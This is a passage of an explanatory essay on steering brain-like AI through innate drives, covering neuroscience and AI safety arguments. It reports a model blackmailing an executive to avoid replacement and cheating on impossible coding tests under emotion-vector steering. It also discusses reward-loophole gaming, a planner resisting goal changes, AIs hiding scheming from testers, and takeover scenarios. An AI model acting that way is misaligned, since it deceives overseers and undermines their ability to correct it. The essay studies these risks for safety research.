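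Byrnes's solution is a large set of circuits, perhaps hundreds or thousands, that he calls Thought Assessors. Each belongs to the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the one that triggers crying. It receives input from many neurons, keeps the connections that help it predict and weakens the rest. If thoughts of kittens shivering in the rain have often come just before tears, the predictor for crying will start to respond to the thought alone. The steering subsystem then receives a signal that crying is likely, without needing any information about kittens.

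So the learning subsystem sends the steering subsystem predictions about crying, sweet tastes, danger and much else. The steering subsystem sends back rewards and signals that indicate how far off each predictor was. Some of its output is a broadcast of the kind that Gros calls diffusive control, but much of it is more specific. Fruit flies, for example, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre.

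An experiment with rats illustrates how a simple rule can use such predictions. The rats learned that a lever appeared just before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they kept away from it. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, although they had never tasted the water while they needed salt. In Byrnes's explanation, one learned predictor still rated the lever as bad, while another predicted a salty taste. An inborn rule, which did not have to involve levers, combined "salt soon" with "body short of salt" and overrode the bad rating.

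Much of this is still hypothesis. Byrnes presents his model of motivation as his own view, not a consensus among neuroscientists, and Asterisk describes the details of the theory as far from validated.

### From an empty stomach to a plan

Hunger is one of the few drives that researchers have traced most of the way from an inborn signal to a learned preference. The signal starts with AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, which respond to an empty stomach. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, artificially activated these neurons in mice and measured dopamine in part of the striatum. Dopamine hardly changed when there was no food around, but when food appeared, the mice released much more of it than usual. The AgRP neurons seem to work by reducing inhibition, since activating them roughly halved the rate of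 inhibitory signals that reached the dopamine neurons.

The effect was specific to food. Activating the hunger neurons did not increase the dopamine response to a plastic tube, and it reduced the response to cocaine. The effect also depended on experience. Chocolate-flavoured pellets produced a modest response on the first day mice encountered them and a much larger one on a later day. The hunger signal thus increases the value of things the mouse has already learned to recognise as food.

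Bacharach and colleagues also silenced the dopamine neurons, but only when a mouse approached food. The mice approached it as often as before but ate much less. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports an earlier experiment in which researchers stimulated the hunger neurons before a meal. After a single trial, mice overate the food that had followed the stimulation.

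To learn which foods are worth eating, an animal also needs a signal that arrives after the meal. Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, gave mice two drinks with different flavours. A tube delivered sugar into a mouse's stomach when the mouse licked one drink, and only water when it licked the other. After six days, the mice's preference for the flavour paired with sugar had risen from 35% to 81%. In mice whose dopamine neurons the researchers silenced during training, the preference hardly changed (from 48% to 53%).

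The teaching signal is crude and carries no information about flavours. Sensors in the intestine detect glucose, and about 48 seconds after nutrients enter the stomach, dopamine rises in a small part of the amygdala. Fructose, which these sensors do not detect, has no such effect. When Grove and colleagues triggered dopamine release in that part of the amygdala 20 seconds after a mouse licked a calorie-free drink, the mouse developed a lasting preference for the drink's flavour.

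Once a mouse knows that a food is nutritious, it can do without the dopamine teaching signal for a while. Silencing the dopamine neurons did not make the mice eat less of familiar foods with calories. It also did not stop them from learning to avoid a flavour that made them ill, so this kind of learning must depend on some other signal.

A person can do much more with the same kind of start. Suppose someone tries a new cake and it tastes wonderful. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem sends a reward, and the predictors learn to respond to thoughts of that cake. Weeks later, the idea of buying one comes to mind. If the predicted result is good enough, the thought persists and leads to others, such as which shop sells the cake and when it closes. If another thought seems better, such as taking a nap, it replaces the first. The person might cross town to another grocery store, although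 people have no inborn rule about shops. All the modelling and most of the comparison of options happen in the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem judges which thoughts are good, using a short list of predictions and the state of the body.

Byrnes therefore distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals. An explicit goal, such as "I want to get out of debt", results from a long interaction between drives and learned ideas. For example, a person may have learned to connect debt with losing a warm home or the respect of friends. Someone who knew every rule in the hypothalamus would still need to know that person's history to predict the goal.

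### What a steering subsystem could contain

An engineer who built a brain-like AI would have to decide what to put in its steering subsystem. Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients into three kinds:

| Ingredient | Possible examples | In people | In future general AI, by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| What general intelligence requires | curiosity, attention to human speech | yes | yes |
| Other human drives | sympathy, guilt, hunger, fear of spiders | usually | no |
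| Anything else a programmer might invent | increasing a bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | no | yes |

Curiosity is probably necessary early in training, when the system knows nothing and has no other reason to explore. Later, a system that wanted to invent a better solar cell would look for information anyway, because it would have learned that this helps. Curiosity alone may not be enough, since a system could spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. Human newborns seem to have innate mechanisms that direct their attention to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need something similar.

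He argues that sympathy and guilt are different because people can be highly intelligent without the usual social drives. High-functioning sociopaths understand language and science, carry out elaborate plans and can answer questions about ethics correctly, but ethics does not motivate them. This is good evidence that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but weaker evidence that an intelligent system could have motives unlike any animal's, because sociopaths still have many ordinary human drives. Game-playing programs are better evidence for that. The chess program AlphaZero developed superhuman strategies from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, without anything like hunger or fear.

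Byrnes thinks developers will give brain-like AI strange motives because such motives are easy to program and work well at first. A researcher who wanted an AI to make money would probably reward it for increasing a bank balance. While the AI was not very capable, it would learn to do something useful, but once it was capable enough, it might borrow money or hack into the bank's website. Human social drives take a lot of work to copy because nobody knows exactly how the brain implements them, and an AI can be intelligent without them. A drive to do what a supervisor wants would be safer than a drive to increase a bank balance, but Byrnes says nobody knows how to program that either.

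The argument applies mainly to AI with this kind of design. Language models learn from human writing, and their developers then train them on human judgements of which answers are good, so their motives do not start from a single number like a bank balance. Asterisk accepts that Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety if language models turn out to be enough for general AI.

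Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and neuroscientist, draws a much more reassuring conclusion from a similar division of the brain. In *A Thousand Brains*, he distinguishes the neocortex from an "old brain" responsible for drives such as greed and self-preservation. He argues that the neocortex learns how the world behaves but has no aims of its own. In Byrnes's paraphrase of the argument, a machine that copies only the neocortex would be no more dangerous than a map on a table.

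Byrnes replies that nobody intends to leave the map unused. A useful general AI needs a part that sets its goals, and its safety depends on how people design that part, which Hawkins says little about. Byrnes also finds a contradiction in the book. Hawkins describes "us" as the intelligent model in the neocortex, which hopes for a better future while an ignorant old brain threatens to ruin everything. If the neocortex has no goals, it cannot hope for anything. In Byrnes's view, the wish to understand the universe depends on inborn drives as much as hunger does, even though people identify with the wish and often experience hunger as an intrusion.

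Hawkins is right that a model of the world need not have drives. But if Byrnes is right about curiosity, a system needs some drives to learn a good model, at least at first. A developer could perhaps remove them once the model was complete. Hawkins's argument would then apply to a system that only answers questions, but not to one that acts on its own.

### Evidence from brain cells

If the learning subsystem runs a few general algorithms and the steering subsystem contains many special rules, their cells should differ. The learning subsystem could repeat the same circuit many times, while the steering subsystem would need different circuits for different jobs. Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that recent atlases of the mouse brain show this pattern. To make such an atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells,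 group similar cells into types and record where in the brain each type occurs.

The atlases show the greatest variety of cell types in deep brain regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists had long expected the cortex to have the most types, because it supports the most advanced thinking. But different areas of the cortex have largely the same types, even though one may process images and another language.

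Chen and Macosko describe the difference with power laws, in which the number of cell types grows as the number of neurons raised to some exponent. The exponent is well below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. With illustrative exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, a region with ten times as many neurons would have 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and 16 times as many in the steering subsystem. The low exponent in the learning subsystem could help explain how the human cortex doubled in size, compared with that of chimpanzees, in only six million years. Evolution could add copies of an existing circuit without having to produce new ones.

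Swallowing shows why the steering subsystem might need so much variety. A brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing, so that food does not enter the airway. No other behaviour can reuse that sequence, and hundreds of other behaviours need their own circuits.

The atlases are solid evidence of where the cell types are, but they support Byrnes's theory less directly, because a brainstem that only managed breathing, swallowing and digestion would also need many kinds of cell. Counting cell types does not show that these cells train the cortex to pursue particular goals. Chen and Macosko cite other experiments that come closer to showing this, since stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching or nausea. Their interpretation is not independent of Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the idea of the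 two subsystems and for helping with the writing.

The division resembles Paul MacLean's 1960s theory that the brain consists of a reptilian core, a later emotional layer and a recent neocortex. Neuroscientists have abandoned that theory, and Byrnes agrees that it is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three parts. He proposes that both of his subsystems are ancient and that the learning subsystem has grown much larger in some animals. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of learning structures, takes up 22% of a frog's brain, 51% of a chicken's and 87% of a human's.

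*Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) instead describes a hierarchy with many levels, which evolution built by adding circuits to older ones. In this view, the cortex controls behaviour indirectly, by sending its output to older movement centres below it. What we call attention may result from competition between these outputs at bottlenecks further down. The older circuits would then help determine which of the cortex's commands take effect, as well as sending rewards.

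Animals without a cortex show how much the older circuits can do. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* describes cats whose entire cortex had been removed. In the first days after surgery, a cat that walked into a corner kept pushing its head against the wall. Later it turned aside as soon as its whiskers touched an obstacle. Such cats often behave in superficially normal ways.

Byrnes could accept most of this, since he also says that the steering subsystem can act without the learner. The disagreement is about whether two parts are enough to describe the brain. If the hierarchical account is right, describing the brain as a learner with a reward function leaves out much of what keeps an animal's behaviour within bounds, and an AI with only those two parts would lack it too.

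### Steered optimizers

In 2020, Byrnes compared this arrangement with the one in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, where an outside process shapes an algorithm that may itself turn out to be an optimizer (a system that searches for plans that score well). What Byrnes called a steered optimizer instead learns throughout a single long life, while another part monitors it and sends corrections.

| | Selection from outside | Steering |
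|---|---|---|
| What programmers write | a process that tests and adjusts algorithms | the learner and the part that steers it |
| When correction happens | after a run, by changing the algorithm | during the run, by sending rewards and other signals |
| Number of runs | perhaps millions | as few as one |
| Where a goal comes from | the algorithm that training happens to find | the learner's interpretation of the signals |

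The human brain fits both columns. Evolution selected among whole brains over many generations, and the steering subsystem corrects the learner within each lifetime. Most language models are closer to the selection column, because their weights stop changing before the public uses them.

Even programmers who write the learner themselves cannot write its goal directly, because it starts without concepts. If they want it to make paperclips, nothing in the new program represents a paperclip, and by the time it has formed the concept, its inner workings are too complicated to edit reliably. The programmers can only reward it when paperclips appear and hope that it learns the intended goal.

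A steered learner can also anticipate how the signals will change it. For example, some people avoid an addictive drug because they fear becoming addicted. Byrnes imagines an alien who wanted humans to take the drug and so designed their brains to crave it after the first dose. The design would work on anyone who tried the drug by accident, but not on people who understood the design and liked their present goals. Many productivity tricks are a milder case, because people use them to manage the rewards they will feel later.

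### How long the weaker part can stay in charge

Human drives show that simple signals can direct an intelligent learner. People used their intelligence to invent farming, cooking and central heating, which all serve needs that the hypothalamus can detect. Steering can be reliable even when the result is complicated. For example, almost every child learns a language, and Byrnes attributes this partly to an inborn mechanism that marks speech sounds as important.

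Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, he suggested giving AI "maternal instincts" instead of trying to dominate it (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him as saying that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves.

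Hinton developed the comparison at a science festival in October 2026, covered in ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). A baby's cry can determine what its mother does because her instincts push her to respond. She may wish she could sleep, but she would not want to lose those instincts, since she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton hopes that, for the same reason, an AI able to rewrite its own code would keep its concern for people.

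The cry does little by itself in this example. It works because evolution had already given the mother a strong interest in the baby's welfare, and she decides what the cry means. A mother does not stop the doctor when her baby cries during a vaccination, so the baby influences her without being in charge. The comparison supports the idea that inborn drives can make a capable agent care for a weaker one, but it does not show that the weaker one can decide what happens. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton told his audience in 2025 that he did not know how to build such an instinct. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) still describes the proposal as theoretical.

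Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, published a design in 2022 that is more like an engineering plan. A fixed module calculates a cost, which works somewhat like discomfort, and a trainable module learns to predict that cost. The AI uses a model of the world to look for actions with a low predicted cost. LeCun has called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, and has suggested empathy and submission to humans as built-in objectives. But a fixed module cannot contain a learned concept of submission, just as the hypothalamus cannot contain a concept of debt. The trainable module has to connect the concept to the cost, and it may do so incorrectly.

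Two objections apply to all these proposals. The first is that a simple signal fits many goals. An AI that earns rewards when a bank balance rises might come to value profitable work, the number in the bank's records or the reward itself. As long as honest work is the only way it knows to raise the balance, it will behave the same way whichever of these it values. Red doors, similarly, could not show whether an agent was looking for doors or for red things.

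The other objection is that a capable learner can satisfy the signal in ways its designers did not want. People do this with refined sugar, which satisfies a taste that once led them to nutritious food. Chen and Macosko compare this with an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. The AI drove in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race, because this earned more points.

A more capable learner is more likely to find loopholes in its reward. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 exploits a loophole, and that doing so yields more reward than doing the intended task. A learner that considers ten plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. One that considers 10,000 has a 63% chance, and one that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one. If the designers close nine loopholes out of ten, the chance of finding one among 100,000 plans falls to 63%, but a learner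 that considers a million plans is again almost certain to find one. The fact that drives steer people well is therefore limited evidence that similar drives would steer learners much more capable than people.

Defenders of steering can answer that the brain uses more than one signal. It checks sweetness twice, on the tongue and later in the gut. In Grove and colleagues' experiments, neurons in the amygdala responded less and less to an artificial sweetener during a single session, while their response to real sugar stayed the same. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI may be hard to align partly because its objectives are much simpler than the brain's system of many opposing drives. Adding signals would also reduce the number of goals that fit all of them. But the check in the gut can also be bypassed, since Grove and colleagues taught mice to like a calorie-free drink by triggering dopamine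 directly. People also become addicted despite their many opposing drives.

Byrnes has suggested making the steering part more complex by including AI systems that are weaker than the learner but run faster and in many copies, with tools for inspecting the learner's thoughts. Such a system might recognise a loophole that a fixed rule would miss. But it would need to understand much of what the learner was doing, which would move it away from the blind end of the range. Byrnes also hopes that designers could give the learner a motive not to undermine the steering. He is not at all confident that either idea would work, because the learner's goals could still change as it learned and reflected.

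Hinton's hope depends on a learner protecting the goals it already has, but this tendency also makes a steered learner hard to correct. A mother protects her maternal instincts because she already cares about her baby, and people avoid an addictive drug because they already care about something else. An AI that had come to care only about a bank balance would have the same reason to resist a change. Steering would therefore have to produce the right goal before the learner could defend a wrong one.

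## Predicting and steering general AI

An AI can defend its current goal only if some part of it can foresee a change to that goal and act to prevent it. A planner might do this, but a fatigue variable cannot. The two also differ in how easily people can predict and redirect them. The decision to give up is a small-scale example of this difference.

Suppose two AI systems work on the same research problem, and each usually stops after about an hour. One has a fatigue score that rises by one point a minute, and it stops working when the score reaches 60. The other is a planner, which stops when the expected value of continuing falls below the cost of the computing time.

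An observer with a clock can predict when the fatigue-driven system will stop, but not whether it will have solved the problem by then. The planner's stopping time is harder to predict, because the observer would need to know what it has found so far and what it expects to find next. But an observer who knows only the planner's goal, and that it plans well, can predict that it won't quit one step short of a solution. Similarly, a weak chess player can't predict a champion's next move but can predict that the champion will win.

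Suppose both systems get a computer that is ten times as fast. The fatigue-driven system still works for an hour, whether or not the extra computation helps. The planner recalculates and may finish in ten minutes or try an approach that used to be too slow. If it has misjudged the new computer, it will recalculate badly.

An engineer who wants the fatigue-driven system to stop after half an hour instead of an hour can double the rate at which it tires. Raising the planner's penalty on computing time will make it drop unpromising problems much sooner but may hardly change how long it works on promising ones. This uneven effect is probably better, but it is harder to check in advance.

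The planner may also have a reason to prevent the change. Suppose it values a solution at 100 points and estimates a 0.8 probability of finding one. If the engineer's change would lower that probability to 0.5, preventing the change is worth 30 points. The planner would try to prevent it only if it foresaw the change, had some means of stopping it, and valued nothing else (such as the engineer's wishes) enough to outweigh the 30 points.

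| Question | Blind regulator | Intelligent controller | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must an observer know to predict it? | its rule, settings and present state | its goal, its model and its options | inference, with some support from small networks whose stored plans predict their moves |
| What do its errors look like? | the usual response where it does not fit | organised action towards a wrong goal or from a wrong model | evidence for blind rules, from load balancing; mostly inference for general AI |
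| How does it meet new situations? | with the same rule | with a new response, as far as its model reaches | evidence from simple regulators and game-playing networks |
| Does it have reason to resist change? | no | yes, if the change threatens its goal and nothing it values outweighs this | inference, plus tests in artificial scenarios |
| What does one adjust to steer it? | a set point, rate or gain | its goal, its information or its options | evidence from small systems at both ends |

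### Whether language models fail consistently

A planner with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models do. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers to the same question differ. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0% for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 100% for one whose answers vary but are right on average.

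For example, suppose a model writes a program many times and passes a certain test in 80% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8, which is 0.2 below the target. The squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The error is their sum, 0.2, and the variance, which is the incoherent part, makes up 80% of it.

In most experiments, Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included difficult science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

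Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer answers were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate. This does not show that long reasoning causes incoherence, because getting lost early may make a model reason for longer.

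Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but their errors were not reliably more consistent. Consistency rose with size on easy questions and fell on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They learned where the target was sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

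Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue from theory that only a vanishingly small share of possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective. This argument is weak because training doesn't pick systems at random. For example, only a tiny share of possible networks write grammatical English, yet training easily produces them.

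The measure also limits the conclusion, because for any single test scored as pass or fail, the error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A program that fails 1% of the time is therefore 99% incoherent, even if every failure is deliberate sabotage. Inconsistent results can come from a system that pursues a harmful plan occasionally but competently. The comparison of longer and shorter answers largely avoids this problem, because the two halves had similar scores.

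Hägele and colleagues also note that bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective or because the objective itself was wrong. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind, but worry that it will dominate where developers specify an objective badly, as models become more capable and the other errors shrink. The study therefore provides little evidence about reward gaming, which is one of the main reasons to fear consistent failure.

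In some settings, averaging several answers reduces inconsistent errors. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, then 75% of the error is incoherent. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.075 and the incoherent share to 43%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

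In a study reported in 2025, Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models long simulated tasks that required keeping quantities near a target or in balance with one another, much as a body does with food and water. The models often did this well at first. In some runs, they then fell into the same pattern of pushing one quantity ever higher, ignoring its target or neglecting the others, and they usually did not recover. Other runs stayed on track to the end.

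An observer could have predicted the direction of this failure, but not when it would start. The failure also shows that a model can understand the idea of balance without reliably maintaining it, whereas a thermostat maintains a balance with no understanding. These models are now old, so the result is better evidence that such a failure is possible than of how common it is today.

### Steering a model through its emotion concepts

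If a language model contained something like a mood, developers might be able to steer the model by adjusting one general signal instead of specifying every response. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt each one. As a model reads text, its internal activity at each point is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over the stories for one emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. The result is a direction in the model's activity, called an emotion vector. Activity along these vectors depended on meaning as well as on emotional words. For instance, it changed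 when the painkiller dose a user reported taking was dangerous instead of safe and the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

The vectors also affected what the model preferred. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 212 points means the model would choose the higher-rated activity about 77% of the time.

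Two further tests concerned harmful behaviour. In one, the model acts as an email assistant at a company and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In the other, it has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. The table gives results for one version of the email scenario and for one coding task, adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The researchers added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the usual strength of the model's activity.

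| Change to the model's activity | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven such coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from desperation to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

The coding test is another case of deciding when to give up. Without steering, activity along the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed and dropped once a trick passed the tests. Repeated failure leads a zebrafish to stop. In the model, the signal that rose with failure made cheating more likely, whereas a calm model was more likely to report that the task was impossible. Failure alone therefore does not determine whether a system quits, continues or breaks the rules.

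The emotion vectors resemble diffuse modulation in that adding a small amount of the same vector changed behaviour in very different tasks, though the vector contained no instruction to blackmail or cheat. They differ from diffuse modulation in Gros's sense because they represent a specific concept and add to the network's activity instead of changing its gain. Sofroniew and colleagues did not study whether the model feels anything, but they found no emotional state that persists in its activity. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the present text, and the model can use earlier text to keep track of a character's feelings.

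Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary on the study, suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring and intervention could be useful for language models. Monitoring is attractive because a model steered towards desperation could cheat without showing desperation in its writing, so someone who only read its reasoning would have missed the cause.

Intervention is less straightforward. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger reduced it, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Very strong steering away from calm often had the same result. An engineer who measured only blackmail might have mistaken the drop for an improvement. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, apparently because the model had fewer moral reservations. So a general signal can control behavior effectively but imprecisely. These results come from one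 model in a few artificial scenarios.

### The argument that goal-directed control takes over

Some AI safety researchers expect any mixture of crude signals and planning to be temporary. They think something that pursues a goal will come to control any sufficiently capable AI, whatever its designers intended.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2023), in *Wildfire of strategicness*, imagines a mind that makes many difficult goals achievable without itself pushing strongly for any of them. His argument then has four steps:

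1. Some element of the mind starts to act strategically, choosing actions in any available domain for their effect on the long-term future.
2. The other elements are useful for many goals, so they are useful for this element's goal too. Each one it recruits makes it better at recruiting others.
3. The other elements do not resist, since resisting would mean pushing strongly for something.
4. To block every route to a takeover, the rest of the mind would have to understand takeovers, and the strategic element could use that understanding.

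The goal then spreads through the mind like a fire through dry grass, and more capability means more fuel.

Drinking coffee is a modest human example of the second step. A tired person who wants to finish a report has learned that caffeine can weaken the signal that would otherwise stop them, and this knowledge lets them, as a planner, manage a blind regulator. But coffee only postpones sleep, because the person can't change most of the machinery that makes them tired.

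Benson-Tilsen calls the argument very far from watertight. One commenter objected to the third step, because a mind can lack an overall goal even when its parts push hard. Two evenly matched teams can pull on a rope without moving it, and either would resist a newcomer who tried to take the rope. Benson-Tilsen accepted this as a good point, but expects the parts of a mind to be separable enough for a newcomer to use them.

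The fourth step also seems too strong. A lock keeps out burglars without understanding burglary, and a computer can deny one program access to another by a fixed rule. Such rules have gaps, and a more capable planner will find more of them, so the step is more plausible for very capable minds. The first step still has the least support, since the argument assumes that the strategic element appears and does not explain where that element gets its initial skill.

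Byrnes offers such an explanation in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and by "ruthless sociopath" he means an AI that lies and cheats whenever this helps it and doesn't care whether people live or die. He expects such an AI unless someone invents techniques that don't yet exist. His argument is mainly about AI that learns by reinforcement and plans with a model of the world, not about today's language models.

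Byrnes observes that random actions would almost never build an innovative company or a new science. If an AI can do such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism, or it imitates people who already know what to do.

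Several commenters doubted that these are the only options. People also learn from random surprises, for example, which is neither imitation nor an obviously dangerous kind of planning. Another suggestion was to have an AI think for a long time, then train it on the best and kindest of its own results. Byrnes replied that mistakes would enter the training data and accumulate unless something checked the results against reality. He added that he would probably have heard of any other general approach to superintelligence, which is a reasonable guess from someone who knows the field but does not prove that none exists.

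The next premise is that imitation cannot go far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for thousands of years, and asks whether they would invent new fields of science and then build further fields on those, as humanity has done since the Stone Age. He thinks today's kind of model could not, because it learns little that lasts after training. It would be like asking a series of people who had never seen linear algebra to develop it, giving each an hour and only their predecessors' notes.

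Language models have since produced original results in mathematics and science, which makes it harder to argue that they depend on what people already know. The sealed box is a much more demanding test, though, and a model that passed it would probably need to keep updating its weights. Byrnes argues that something would then have to select which new ideas to keep, based on what works. Over time, these ideas would replace what the model had learned from people, including their decency.

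Whether that follows depends on what else goes into the training. Suppose each round of learning replaces 10% of the influences on a model's behaviour. After 50 rounds, only about 0.5% of the original influence remains. But if a fifth of the new material in every round trains the model's character, character training's share of the influence approaches 20% instead of zero. One commenter proposed essentially this, and added that people interpret new experiences in the light of values they already have. The proposal answers the claim that good character must fade, but stronger incentives could still overcome it, since a 20% share might be too little if the other 80% rewarded breaking the rules.

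Byrnes's last premise is that consequentialism is ruthless by default. An algorithm that looks for any way to maximise an objective will turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". Many reinforcement learning programs have found similar loopholes in their rewards.

Humans are a counterexample, since they plan but are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's rewards. He thinks humans show that a solution probably exists, but not that developers will find it. A commenter replied that evolution produced real kindness without understanding how, because people who seemed like bad allies did worse. Developers could select AI systems in a similar way, and they have an advantage over our ancestors because they can examine a system's internal activity and test it in many situations.

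Byrnes answers that a very capable AI could work out what its testers were looking for. If developers found signs of scheming and trained against them, they might only teach the AI to hide its thoughts. This is a serious problem for selection by behaviour, and it gets worse as the AI becomes more capable relative to its testers. But it only gives us reason to expect that some ruthless systems would pass, whereas Byrnes claims that every system would be ruthless.

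He has at least described results that would surprise him, such as an AI that developers trained from scratch by reinforcement learning alone, with no imitation of people, and that turned out not to be ruthless. Such an experiment would distinguish between his two explanations much better than current language models can, because their developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

### Agents as coalitions

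Ngo, whose goal-models came up earlier, offers a different picture of what a very capable agent might become. *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom*, an essay in the same series as Ngo's work on this topic, summarises the view Ngo wants to replace. On that view, an AI's goals become more systematic as it becomes more intelligent, until it maximises one simple thing that is worthless to people.

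Ngo proposes instead that an agent consists of cooperating and competing subagents, which have subagents of their own. Posting as ricraz in *ricraz's shortform*, he says the subagents are built up from simple heuristics and become more goal-directed at higher levels. This resembles Minsky's picture of the mind.

A single maximiser is a poor way to combine several goals. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every cake they get equally, and they build an AI that maximises a weighted average of their interests, with a weight of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob. With ten cakes, giving them all to Alice scores 6, an equal split scores 5, and giving them all to Bob scores 4, so the AI gives Alice everything. With equal weights, all divisions score the same, and the slightest additional reason could decide the split. If instead one of them cuts the supply in half and the other chooses, both get a fair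 share, and neither gains by lying about what they want.

Ngo thinks a mind could use procedures like these internally. Its subagents might bet on predictions, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on what to value. In the running example, one subagent might bid to keep working on the problem while another bids to start something more useful. The mind would stop working on the problem when the second subagent outbid the first, without needing a fatigue variable or a central planner.

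This is a good reply to the claim that greater intelligence must lead to a single goal. Companies and countries achieve things that no individual could, and many of them remain coalitions. But the theory is at an early stage, as Ngo admits, and a coalition can be unstable. Its members may hand power to one leader, or one of them may find a way to seize it, as Benson-Tilsen's argument predicts. A defender of the theory can answer that dictatorships often fall behind their rivals, but that answer applies only if the AI has rivals.

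A coalition may also be unsafe for people, because fair bargaining between subagents will not produce concern for human welfare if none of them has it. Under this proposal, developers trying to steer a system would want to know which subagents exist, how much influence each has, and whether the rules let one exclude the rest.

### Bounded alignment

If Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen are right, general AI will become more like an intelligent controller. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) instead expects it to resemble an animal, whose behaviour comes from the interaction of drives, perception, memory and a changing environment. He calls such an agent an autonomous complex adaptive system. Its values would develop through the same interactions and could change as it learned. Nobody could list all the situations it would meet or calculate what it would do in each.

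Minai argues that usefulness and safety conflict. A robot that waits tables needs to be creative, behave flexibly and revise its plans, because customers constantly do unexpected things. The same abilities would let it deceive or disobey. He therefore considers perfect alignment impossible in principle, and recommends aiming for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. People expect roughly the same of one another and of trained animals.

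How much harm Minai's standard allows depends on how many decisions the agents make. If a million agents each make a thousand decisions a day and 99.999% are acceptable, 10,000 decisions a day are still unacceptable. One attack on a power grid would matter far more than a few rude replies to customers, so a useful version of the standard would need a much lower limit for severe harm than for minor offences.

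His argument from complexity also proves less than he suggests. A thermostat can keep a house within a few degrees of its setting all winter, even though nobody can predict the weather hour by hour for that long. An engineer may likewise be able to limit what an AI can do without predicting everything it will try. Such a limit is harder to maintain when the system looks for ways around it, which is a stronger reason for pessimism than complexity alone.

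Minai also assumes that a useful general AI must set its own goals and have drives such as self-preservation. The success of language models makes this requirement doubtful, as it does Gros's similar claim about emotions. It may still be true of AI that works alone for years and has to decide what is worth doing.

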